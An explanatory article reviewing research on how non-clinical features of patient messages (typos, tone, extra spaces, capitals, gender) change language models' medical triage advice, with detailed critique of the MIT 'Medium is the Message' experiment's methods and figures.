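# How typos, tone, gender and other non-clinical details change medical advice from language models

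## How medical advice from a language model is tested for sensitivity to wording

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People ask these chatbots whether a symptom needs a doctor, and some health services use similar models to sort messages from patients. Patients differ in spelling, vocabulary, temperament and command of English. Researchers in medical AI test whether these differences change the advice when the medical facts stay the same.

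Suppose a patient writes: "I have had pain in my lower back for two weeks. It gets worse when I sit. I have no fever and no numbness. Should I see a doctor?" A second patient writes: "ugh my lower bakc realy hurts, two weeks now!! worse when i sit. no fever no numbness. shoud i see a docter??" Both messages give the same location, duration and trigger of the pain, and both rule out the same two warning signs. A model might answer the second patient more warmly, but it should recommend the same thing to both.

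Spelling and tone are non-clinical features here, meaning they should not affect the right medical decision in that case. A perturbation is a deliberate edit to a text to see whether the model's answer changes. The baseline is the unedited message together with the model's answers to it, and a flip is a change of decision between two versions of the same case.

Misspellings like "docter" are common. *Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries* (Jadhav, Andrews and colleagues, 2014) examined the most frequent English-language searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic's health website between June 2011 and May 2013, and found that about 12% contained at least one misspelling. The researchers treated any word missing from a dictionary of about 275,000 entries as misspelled, so they probably counted a few real names as errors. But the searches averaged only about three words, and a message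 of several sentences gives far more chances for error.

### Why identical text can produce different answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The model uses the whole sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The misspelling "docter" produces a different sequence of tokens from "doctor", so the probabilities can shift a little even if the model handles the two words almost alike.

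A language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, commercial services do not reliably give identical answers to the same prompt. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and this can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. His team asked a 2025 Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens,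 after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and in medical advice the difference can be between going to hospital and staying at home. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running 16 invented patient cases ten times each, with nothing changed between runs, through a model that made a series of clinical decisions. The main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to flag caution over controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had supplied no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% (Qwen3 4B) to 23.7% (Phi-3 Mini), both small models that run on a laptop.

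These changes are resampling noise, and they occur mostly in close decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the main model gave the same result all ten times. Larger commercial models also show this noise. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test in which three chatbots each answered 150 respiratory questions twice. The two answers differed seriously on how urgently the patient needed care in 1.3% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.3% for Grok 4.1.

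### The paired design

Nearly all the experiments on wording use the same design. Researchers give the model a case and record its decision. They then change only one feature that should not matter, submit the new version in a fresh conversation, and compare the two decisions. Because each case serves as its own control, differences between patients do not affect the comparison.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set of edits to a patient's question, posted on a public forum, about arms that "sometimes hurt" after a sneeze. In the more colourful version the arms "really sometimes hurt", and in the uncertain version the closing question becomes "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" The model then answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order a test, referral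 or other medical resource.

A raw count of flipped decisions overstates the effect of the edit, since some would have flipped anyway. Suppose researchers resubmit 100 messages unchanged and 6 decisions flip, then submit reworded versions and 13 flip. The rewording accounts for about 7 of the 13.

That subtraction gives a sound first estimate, but the 7 is easy to misread. If the model recommends a visit with probability p for the original message and q for the reworded one, a single answer to each will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals the average noise of the two versions plus the square of the shift, (q − p)². A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 1 point to the expected flip rate. An excess of 7 in 100 could mean that the recommendation reversed completely for 7 messages and stayed the same for 93, or that the probability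 shifted by about 26 points for every patient. Rewording can also change the probability without raising the flip rate above the noise. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the answer flips 48% of the time when the original is resubmitted and 44% of the time when the reworded version is submitted, so comparing the flip rate only with the original's noise would miss a real effect.

Researchers can reduce the noise, but not eliminate it, by running each version several times and taking the majority answer. Gourabathina and colleagues did this with three runs. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, taking the majority of five runs cut the main model's noise by 39%.

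Subtracting resampling noise shows whether rewording matters at all, but not whether a particular feature, such as gender, matters more than any other change to the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they left gender alone and paraphrased one sentence per case, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

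Yang and colleagues also tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model, on 100 patient cases. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edits had an effect larger than resampling noise. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer distinguishable when compared with the effects of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. The share has to be similar because longer edits cause more flips. On the question of managing at home, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share grew from 5% to 60%.

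The right comparison depends on the claim. A researcher who says that a model treats women differently needs to show that changing the patient's gender alters the advice more than a neutral paraphrase does. That comparison matters little to a patient whose advice changed.

### Accuracy, consistency and direction of error

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the reference label, which is the answer treated as correct and usually comes from clinicians. Consistency is the share of decisions that stay the same between runs or versions, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong. *ALLMTS (2026)* compares ways of making a model follow written triage guidelines, with ten runs on each of 50 cases. Two methods had almost equal consistency scores, 0.974 and 0.970, but the first was right on every run in 47 cases and the second in 43. In one case the second method was wrong all ten times.

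The reverse also happens, with accuracy holding still while individual patients get different advice. In the invented experiment, suppose the model was right about 80 of the 100 original messages, and the 13 flips after rewording fell like this:

| Change in advice (invented example) | Messages | Now wrong | Now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "see a doctor" to "manage at home" | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| From "manage at home" to "see a doctor" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
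| All flips | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, although 13 people got different advice and six who needed a doctor were now told they could stay at home. If only 12 answers had changed, six from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, accuracy would have stayed the same. A test that reported only accuracy would therefore show almost no effect. A similar pattern appeared outside medicine in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks (2026)*, where rewording the instructions mostly changed which tasks the models passed and left the average score about the same.

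Ten of the 13 flips in the table are towards reduced care, meaning less medical attention than before. Some of those ten are improvements, because the patient never needed the visit, so direction has to be read together with the reference label. Abinitha Gourabathina led a 2025 MIT experiment in which models advised patients to stay at home more often when their messages had been edited. In MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, she argued that failing to recommend a needed visit does much more harm than recommending a needless one. Needless visits still use up appointments and tests, so a careful experiment counts both kinds of mistake.

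The direction of the flips also allows a statistical test. If the rewording had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 about 9% of the time, so 100 messages are too few to establish an effect. The same proportions in 1,000 messages would leave little doubt. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the test can miss an edit that pushes some patients towards care and others away from it, because the two directions can balance.

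### What makes a feature non-clinical

Every feature is clinically relevant in some cases. A patient's gender doesn't matter for a splinter, but it changes the likely causes of lower abdominal pain. Tone can matter too. A sudden sense of dread can accompany a heart attack or a severe allergic reaction, and a doctor may want to treat persistent anxiety about health. Even in the message about back pain, "realy hurts" might lead a careful reader to suspect worse pain than "pain" does.

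Before changing any genders, Gourabathina and colleagues tried to exclude cases where gender was medically relevant. They removed those containing words from a list covering pregnancy, reproductive anatomy, gendered conditions and cancers, hormones and fertility procedures, which left 59 of their 100 cancer cases for the gender edits. The list is imprecise. It includes "thyroid" and "ultrasound", which appear in many cases where gender is irrelevant, and it omits chest pain, although the probability of heart disease depends partly on a patient's sex.

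Edits can also damage the medical content, accidentally or deliberately. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested both deleted words and typos such as "dicsharge". One sample deletion removes "icterus" from a question about scleral icterus, a yellowing of the whites of the eyes. The shortened question lacks a clinical fact, so a different answer to it is not evidence that the model is oversensitive to wording.

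The best available safeguard is to show both versions to doctors. Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after the edit. No doctor saw more than one version of a case. The test is good but incomplete, as they acknowledge, because a yes-or-no recommendation can stay the same after a change that a doctor would still consider relevant. Yang and colleagues go further and argue that no rewording of a patient case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning.

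### Edited messages and edited exam questions

Some experiments edit messages like those patients send. They come closest to actual use, and they can show whether a typo would lead a model to tell someone to stay at home. Their weak point is the reference label, because a forum post about sore arms has no answer key. Researchers rely instead on clinicians' judgement, and clinicians sometimes disagree. Critics can always question whether an edit to the patient's own words changed the medical case.

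In other experiments, researchers edit multiple-choice exam questions, most often from MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question includes a vignette, or short written patient case. In one, a 19-year-old woman has had mild fatigue and weakness for a month, and her blood tests show slight anaemia, small red cells and a raised level of one form of haemoglobin. The model must choose among four inherited blood disorders. Researchers can leave the vignette unchanged and edit only the options, by reordering them, adding wrong ones or replacing the correct one with "none of the other answers". Because the exam has an answer key, a computer can score thousands of answers. If accuracy falls when only the order has changed, the cause is disputed, but it cannot be the medical facts, because they are identical.

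Exam questions are a poor guide to how a model will advise a patient. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) object in *CLEAR* that such tests usually assume that the correct answer is among the options and that the question contains the information needed to find it. A patient with a sore back offers no options and may leave out the most important symptom. Exams also set different tasks, such as naming a blood disorder from laboratory values rather than deciding whether someone should be seen this week. Using exam questions and editing patient messages can overlap as methods. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in MedQA vignettes, which let them keep the answer key but raised the same doubt as editing a message, about whether the edit changed the meaning.

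## The MIT experiment on typos, tone, layout and gender in patient messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied the paired design to patients' own messages in *The Medium is the Message*, a widely reported experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They made nine kinds of edit to about 200 messages and tested four language models on them. They presented the work in June 2025 at a computing conference on fairness and accountability. According to MIT News, Gourabathina began by swapping gender cues in patient notes and was surprised to find that formatting errors, such as extra blank spaces, also changed the answers.

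The experiment tested four models. GPT-4 was OpenAI's commercial model of 2023. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B are two sizes of a model that Meta released for download in 2024, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Palmyra-Med is a 2023 medical model with 20 billion parameters. All four are several generations behind the chatbots of late 2026, and the percentages below apply only to them.

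### The patients and their questions

One set of messages, OncQA, concerns cancer. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) created it for *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. GPT-4 wrote 100 short patient records, each with a question from the patient, and an oncologist edited them for realism. In one, a 51-year-old woman with melanoma who began two immunotherapy drugs a month ago asks whether a new rash is a side effect.

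The other set contains real posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask clinicians health questions. These posts are longer and messier. In one, a 21-year-old woman describes having a seizure and then her first migraine less than three weeks later, and says that neither her parents nor a nurse practitioner will take her seriously.

The researchers removed cases in which gender mattered medically, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. This left 61 of the 100 cancer cases and 147 of the 175 forum posts, or 208 in all. Yet they calculate their totals from 225 cases. With ten versions of each case and three answers to each version, that gives the 6,750 answers per model they report, whereas 208 cases would give 6,240. They do not explain the difference, which is too small to overturn the results but leaves it unclear exactly which cases went into the averages.

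The filter also let through cases in which gender arguably matters. In one of the paper's example forum posts, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. Doctors have long decided this with a risk score that adds a point for being female, although European guidelines dropped the point in 2024. A model that answered a man differently might have been applying the score.

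### The nine edits

Llama-3-8B wrote four of the edits from short instructions, and simple rules in code made the other five. The examples below are based on the melanoma case.

| Edit | Made by | Example or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | Llama-3-8B | "51-year-old female" becomes "51-year-old male" |
| Gender removed | Llama-3-8B | "51-year-old individual", with "they" for "she" |
| Uncertain language | Llama-3-8B | "I think I've developed a rash" |
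| Colourful language | Llama-3-8B | "Oh god, I've developed a rash" |
| Exclamation marks | Rule | "over the past few days!" |
| Typos | Rule | "over the pastV feWw days" |
| Extra blanks | Rule | One to three blanks or line breaks at 1.5% of positions, often inside a word |
| Lower case | Rule | "i've developed a rash" |
| Capitals | Rule | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH" |

The researchers chose the edits to represent six groups of patients. The gender edits represent women and people who are non-binary or use gender-neutral pronouns. Uncertain language represents patients with health anxiety, and colourful language represents those with a dramatic manner. Typos and stray spaces represent people who are not used to computers or have limited English. They also imitate errors that software can introduce before a message reaches the model.

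Some of these stand-ins are better than others. The typo rule inserts or replaces a letter at a random 3% of positions, which produces "somekthing" and capitals in the middle of words. People more often drop letters, hit a neighbouring key or spell by ear, and those with limited English tend to make grammar and vocabulary mistakes that the rule never produces. The gender swap sometimes also changed the gender of people other than the patient. In the seizure post, it turned the boyfriend who caught her into a girlfriend and the sceptical nurse practitioner from a woman into a man.

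In the published example of a message with extra blanks, the word "male" appears twice where a blank should be. In the example with gender removed, the gender field contains "male" when it should be empty. The most likely cause is a typesetting error that turned a symbol for a blank into a word. If the models did receive the word "male", the first edit inserted more than blanks and the second left a gender in the record. The team released its code, so others can check.

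### From a free-text reply to three decisions

The researchers wanted a yes or no answer to each of three questions, which *Sense and Sensitivity* later used too: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether to order a test, referral or other medical resource. More than one answer can be yes, since a doctor might tell the melanoma patient to use a moisturiser and also to come in.

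The models in this experiment wrote free-text replies, although MIT News describes them as answering the three questions directly. The prompt told the model that it was a primary care physician or an oncologist and asked whether the information was sufficient. If so, the model was to recommend treatment, and if not, to list what else it needed. Llama-3-8B then extracted the three answers from each reply. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, put the questions to the models directly and also compared the models with human readers.

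Llama-3-8B rewrote some of the messages, answered them as one of the four models under test, and served as the model judge, a language model that reads and scores another model's free text. The four models produced 27,000 replies in total, 6,750 each. The researchers say they checked the judge's readings by hand, but they give no error rate. Random misreadings would do little harm because they would be just as common with unedited messages and cancel out in the comparison, but misreadings that depend on the edit would not. For instance, if a model answers an excited message in a chattier style, and the judge misclassifies chatty replies more often, some apparent changes of advice would really be changes of style.

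### Three measures of change

Write B for the decision on the original message, E for the decision on the edited one and V for the clinicians' reference label. Each equals 1 if it gives the patient more care and 0 if it gives less. For the visit and resource questions "yes" is more care, and for home management "no" is. With n cases, of which m have a reference label, the three measures are:

- **Treatment shift rate** = (number of cases where B ≠ E) ÷ n. This counts every flip, in either direction.
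- **Reduced care rate** = (number of cases where B = 1 and E = 0) ÷ n. This counts only flips towards less care.
- **Reduced care error rate** = (number of labelled cases where B = 1, E = 0 and V = 1) ÷ m. This counts flips towards less care for patients who, according to the clinicians, needed more.

The models ran at temperature 0.7, a fairly random setting, so their answers could vary even when the message stayed the same. To correct for this, the researchers submitted each message three times, computed the same three rates between answers to the identical original, and subtracted them from the rates for the edited messages. All the figures in the next table include this correction, so a figure can be negative if an edit produced fewer flips of some kind than repetition did.

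### How much each edit changed the advice

Gourabathina and colleagues averaged the results over the four models and both sets of messages. The table gives percentage points above resampling noise for home management and visits. An asterisk marks the two figures that were not statistically significant.

| Edit | Manage: all flips | Manage: less care | Manage: less care in error | Visit: all flips | Visit: less care | Visit: less care in error |
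|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.77 | 3.64 |
| Uncertain | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 | 1.84 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 1.73 | 4.07 | 3.29 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96* | 1.79 | 3.14 | 1.90 | 1.08* |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 1.65 |
| Extra blanks | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 0.94 | 3.95 | 2.40 |
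| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 | 1.32 | 3.85 | 2.89 |
| Capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 | 2.08 | 2.80 | 1.28 |

Every edit changed the advice on home management more often than repetition did. Colourful language had the largest effect, about 13 extra flips per 100 decisions. It also had the largest effect on tests and referrals, at 6.88 points. Every other edit changed those by less than 3 points, and the effect of extra blanks was not significant.

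These per-edit figures are safer to quote than the paper's averages, because the "average" row does not match the rows above it. For home management, the nine reduced care rates have a mean of 3.84, but the average row has 4.55, which the authors round to 5% in the text. For flips on tests and referrals, the mean is 2.25, but the average row has 3.20. The authors may have weighted the edits in a way they do not describe.

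The ranking of the edits is also less informative than it looks. Each of the four edits that Llama-3-8B wrote produced more flips on home management than any of the five rule-based edits. A small model asked to add colour to a message may also rephrase other parts or drop a detail. The researchers reviewed its rewrites and deleted its comments on its own instructions, but they did not compare its edits with neutral paraphrases by the same model. Colourful language also added the most text, lengthening the average cancer case from 115 to 132 and the average forum post from 175 to 193, presumably in words. Yang and colleagues later found that flips increase with the share of the text that changes, so colourful language may have ranked first partly because it was the biggest edit.

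The researchers repeated the test at temperature 0, where the models should give nearly the same answer each time. They write that they assumed a baseline of zero flips and found an average of 24% after the edits, but their table gives 24% for the baseline and between 24% and 32.5% for the edits. The table's figures also fall steadily in the exact order the edits are listed, with gender swapping at the top and colourful language only 1.5 points above the baseline on home management. The text and the table cannot both be right, and neither can be used to confirm the main results until someone explains the conflict.

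### Which way the advice moved

MIT News wrote that the models showed "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine edits. That figure is the treatment shift rate, which counts changes in advice both towards and away from home management. In the paper, the increase in changes towards home management is smaller, from about 1 to 6.5 percentage points depending on the edit.

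The reduced care rate counts only flips towards less care. Every other flip is towards more care, so subtracting this rate from the treatment shift rate gives the extra flips towards more care, provided both are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions imply. For colourful language and home management, the result is 12.93 − 6.52 = 6.41, so colourful language moved about as many patients away from home management as towards it. Uncertain wording moved more patients towards care (6.77) than away from it (3.01), roughly as expected if a model responds to a worried patient with caution. With lower case, nearly all the extra flips were towards managing at home.

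Typos are the most misreported case. Futurism's *Typo Negative* reported that chatbots were more likely to advise against seeking care when a message contained typos, and MIT News gave the same impression. On home management, typos caused 7.01 extra flips, but only 0.96 of these were towards less care, which is within the margin of error of 2.64. The other two measures give the claim some support. Typos significantly raised flips away from a visit, by 1.90 points with a margin of 1.70, and slightly raised the share of patients wrongly left to manage at home, but these effects are among the smallest in the table. Typos clearly made the advice less stable, but there is only weak evidence that they made it less cautious.

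The visit question gives the strongest evidence of a loss of care. For seven of the nine edits, the reduced care rate is higher than the treatment shift rate. Both rates are net of noise, so this means that flips away from a visit became more common than in plain repetition, while flips towards a visit became rarer. With extra blanks, flips away rose by 3.95 points and flips towards fell by about 3, so the share of patients advised to come in would have dropped by roughly 7 points. The treatment shift rate for the same edit is only 0.94 because it adds the rise and the fall together, and a reader who saw only that rate would conclude that extra blanks hardly mattered.

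The paper's discussion section attributes the differences to "overall brittleness in the model's behavior, rather than consistent or directional effects", and describes the aim as demonstrating that responses change. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that accuracy is lost "in ways that reduce care allocation to patients". The visit figures support that claim better than the home management figures do.

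### Wrong advice and unchanged accuracy

The researchers had reference labels for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the forum posts. If those shares held after filtering, about 137 of the 208 cases had a reference label.

The labels for the cancer cases are also open to dispute. In the study that produced OncQA, six radiation oncologists replied to the messages, with one or two doctors per case. Chen and colleagues found that the doctors' agreement on the content of their replies had an average kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors' replies were also short, averaging 34 words against 169 for GPT-4's drafts. A doctor who writes two sentences about booking an appointment may not object to the patient also using a cream at home, but the reply would contain nothing about home management. Gourabathina and colleagues say they kept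 only the highest-rated clinician responses, which should help, but some questions still have more than one acceptable answer.

The errors are considerable if the figures are taken at face value. The share of labelled patients whom the models wrongly switched to home management rose by 5.90 percentage points above noise after colourful language, by 5.07 after a gender swap, and by 1.79 after typos, which was the smallest rise.

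Overall accuracy on the patient messages nevertheless did not change, according to the paper's discussion section, so corrections elsewhere must have balanced the new errors. Typos, blanks and colourful language therefore did not reduce overall accuracy on these messages, although MIT News headed its account with the claim that they reduce a model's accuracy.

### Female and male patients

The researchers also compared the three measures between female and male patients. On the visit question, after most edits, the advice to female patients flipped more often, more of the flips were away from a visit, and more of those were mistakes. On home management, the advice to male patients was less stable, both with unedited messages and after several of the edits, but a greater share of female patients were wrongly told to stay at home.

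The paper highlights that the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients when the messages contained extra whitespace. MIT News repeated the figure without that condition, as if it applied to all the edits.

This comparison lacks the main strength of the paired design because the women and the men are different people with different illnesses, even though both groups' messages had extra blanks. If more of the women in OncQA happened to have borderline symptoms, their advice would flip more easily regardless of how the model treated gender. The sample is also small. With about 137 labelled cases split evenly, a gap of 7 percentage points is about five patients in each group, averaged over the models.

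The gender swap holds the illness constant, and it increased flips towards home management by 5.15 points and flips away from a visit by 4.07. But the published figures combine women rewritten as men with men rewritten as women. If models simply recommended less care for women, these two swaps would shift the advice in opposite directions. The combined figures show that the edit changed the advice, but not which gender the models treated better. Studies designed to answer that question vary only the patient's stated identity.

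### Gender as the model guesses it

A message with no gender markers may still suggest a gender through its style or subject. The researchers removed the markers, asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female, and compared the advice for the two guessed groups. They found gaps similar to those between actual women and men. In the cancer set, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for patients it guessed were female.

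The models were poor at guessing patients' gender. Llama-3-8B did best, with 55% correct compared with 50% for random guessing, and Llama-3-70B and Palmyra-Med guessed "male" too often. The inferred groups were therefore almost unrelated to the patients' real gender, so the gaps between them are not evidence that women received worse advice.

The researchers conclude that a model's perception of a patient's gender is key to understanding its biases. The result does not establish that this perception influenced the advice. The researchers asked for the guess separately, and a model may never form one while answering a medical question. The urgency of a case could also influence the guess. If GPT-4 associates emergencies with men, it would guess "male" for the urgent cases and "female" for the rest. The patients it guessed were male would then get urgent advice more often, even if gender played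 no part in the advice. That association would be a stereotype worth knowing about, but a different fault from giving women worse care.

The same ambiguity affects a non-medical test in which the models had to name people's professions from 1,000 biographies. Accuracy did not differ significantly between women and men, but it did differ between people a model guessed were female and people it guessed were male. A biography that reads like a nurse's makes both "nurse" and "female" more likely guesses, so the two guesses would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A cleaner experiment would keep the neutral message fixed, tell the model that the patient is female or male, and check whether the advice changes.

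### Simulated conversations

The last part of the experiment tested diagnosis instead of advice, using a test called CRAFT-MD. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which was built from 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 from MedQA and the rest about skin diseases. One language model plays a patient and answers questions using only the facts in the vignette. Another plays the doctor and must name the disease without a list of options.

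Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases involving gendered conditions, leaving 1,333. GPT-4 played both sides of the conversations, and the other three models apparently had to diagnose from GPT-4's existing conversations. The cases came in four formats: the full vignette, a conversation with several questions, a conversation with one question, and a summary of the longer conversation. GPT-4 also compared the diagnoses with the correct ones. The researchers left out uncertain and colourful language because clinicians, not patients, had written the vignettes.

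Accuracy fell after every edit in every format. The table gives the size of the fall:

| Edit | Full vignette | Several questions | One question | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Gender removed | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 5.2 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Extra blanks | 8.7 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Lower case | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
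| Capitals | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The average fall was 7.5 for the full vignettes, 7.6 for the longer conversations and 6.9 for the shorter ones, so the figures do not support the paper's claim that conversation amplifies the problem. The conversations also can't be compared with the patient messages, because the researchers measured correct diagnoses in the conversations and changes in advice in the messages.

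On the full vignettes, changing the patient's gender and changing the text to lower case each led to a loss of 7.7. These equal losses are puzzling because gender is a medical fact that can bear on the diagnosis, whereas lower case changes no medical fact and only removes capitals, which carry little information at the start of sentences in any format.

This is stranger in the conversations, because the simulated patient was told to answer each question with a single sentence in everyday language. If the typos and stray whitespace were in the vignette, GPT-4 would probably have left them out of its answers. If the researchers added them to the finished conversation instead, summarizing it would probably have removed them. The paper doesn't specify when the edits were made. Either way, at least one format should have been largely protected from the layout edits, but none was.

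Memorisation is one possible explanation. MedQA questions have been public for years, and a model trained on them may recall the answer from the exact wording, which any edit would disrupt. Johri and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorised the vignettes and found none, though their method can miss cases. Memorisation could explain only the losses on full vignettes, because the conversations had already replaced the original wording.

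Another possible cause is the procedure. If the baseline conversations differed from all the edited ones in some other way, such as the date of the run or the version of GPT-4, every edit would appear to lower accuracy by about the same amount. The researchers controlled for this in the patient messages by resubmitting the originals and subtracting the noise, but they report no such control for the conversations. A test would be to generate new conversations from the unedited vignettes and score them the same way. If accuracy again fell by 7 points, the edits would not be the cause.

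The unit is also unclear, because the paper reports the figures as changes "relative to baseline", which could mean percentage points or a percentage of the original accuracy. In tests by Johri and colleagues, GPT-4 diagnosed 48.6% of full vignettes correctly without answer options but only 13.3% after a one-question conversation, and the small Llama-2-7B scored 6.5%. A drop of 7 percentage points would be more than half of GPT-4's score in the conversation format and more than all of Llama-2-7B's, whereas a relative drop of 7% would lower GPT-4's score by less than one point. The MIT team used newer Llama models, which may have scored higher.

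When a model diagnosed one gender more accurately than the other from the unedited text, the gap mostly persisted after the layout edits but narrowed when the researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender. Removing gender markers may therefore make a medical chatbot fairer, but in this experiment it also lowered accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5, depending on the format. Some of that loss could come from withholding a fact that doctors use. It is hard to say how much, because putting the same vignettes into capitals, which removes no information, lowered accuracy by 6.9 to 8.0.

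## Doctors and models given the same rewritten messages

The MIT experiment compared each model's advice on an edited message with its advice on the original. No doctor read the edited messages, so the results could not show whether changing the advice was a mistake. If more dramatic wording also leads doctors to ask a patient to come in, the edit may have added something medically relevant, and the model may be right to respond to it. A change in the model's advice is more likely to be a mistake if doctors give both versions the same advice.

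The same research group ran two comparisons with human readers, one with medical students in 2025 and one with physicians in 2026.

### Medical students and four models

Gourabathina and colleagues released the first comparison, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, in June 2025. It contains 800 texts. Five hundred are versions of 100 patient messages, half from the cancer set and half from Reddit. Each message has five versions: the original, two with gender edits, one in uncertain language and one in colourful language. The other 300 texts are versions of 100 vignettes, mostly in the style of exam questions. Each vignette has three versions: the original, a dialogue between a doctor and a patient both played by GPT-4, and GPT-4's summary of what the patient said in that dialogue.

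The human readers were 36 American medical students, about one in seven in their first year. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The models were GPT-4 (2023), two sizes of Llama 3 (2024) and a 70-billion-parameter version of Palmyra-Med. Students and models directly answered the three yes-or-no questions from the MIT experiment.

The largest difference appeared before any editing. On the patient messages, the students recommended home management about 37% more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or referral. Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The students were given three worked examples, one with "yes" to all three questions, and a note that a patient can both manage at home and come in. The models' prompt had neither the examples nor the note. A model that treated home management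 as the alternative to a visit would answer "no" whenever it recommended a visit.

The models' answers did depend on how the researchers asked the questions. At temperature 0, putting the three questions in one prompt instead of three separate prompts changed between 11% and 20% of the answers on home management, depending on the model.

### Mutual information as a measure of stability

To compare how far the edits moved students and models, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to one version of a case reveals about the answer to the other. If *a* is the answer to the original and *b* the answer to the edited text, then

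MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. P(a, b) is the share of cases with that combination, and P(a) and P(b) are the overall shares of each answer. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a yes-or-no question gives a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the first answer is no help in predicting the second.

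The table applies the formula to three invented readers, each of whom answers 100 cases twice.

| Invented reader | Yes, then yes | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No, then no | Flips | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes half the time | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Rarely says yes, sometimes flips | 0 | 2 | 2 | 96 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Rarely says yes, never flips | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.14 |

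For the first reader, each of the two unchanged combinations contributes 0.45 × log₂(0.45 ÷ 0.25), or 0.38, and each of the two flipped ones contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.25), or −0.12. The total is 0.53. The third reader never changes an answer but scores far lower, because when nearly every answer is "no" there is little to predict. The measure also ignores the direction of the relationship, so a reader who said "yes" half the time and then reversed every answer would get a perfect 1.

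Gourabathina and colleagues found higher mutual information for the students than for the models on nearly every question and edit, and concluded that gender and style influence models more. They chose this measure because the models' answers were so close to all "no" or all "yes" that averages could hardly show a shift. But when nearly all answers are the same, mutual information is low however stable they are. The students split their answers more evenly, so they could score higher even if they flipped more often. Comparing the two groups' flip rates, with the noise subtracted, would have been a better test.

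The colourful edits also seem to have changed the students' answers a great deal. The students' majority answer on home management matched the models' majority answer for 38% of the original cancer messages and 94% of the colourful versions. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute such increases mainly to fewer recommendations of home management and more recommendations of tests and referrals. Most of the models already recommended home management for almost none of the cancer messages, so most of the change must have come from the students. If the models' majority answer was "no" throughout, the students recommended home management for 31 of the 50 original messages and only 3 of the colourful ones.

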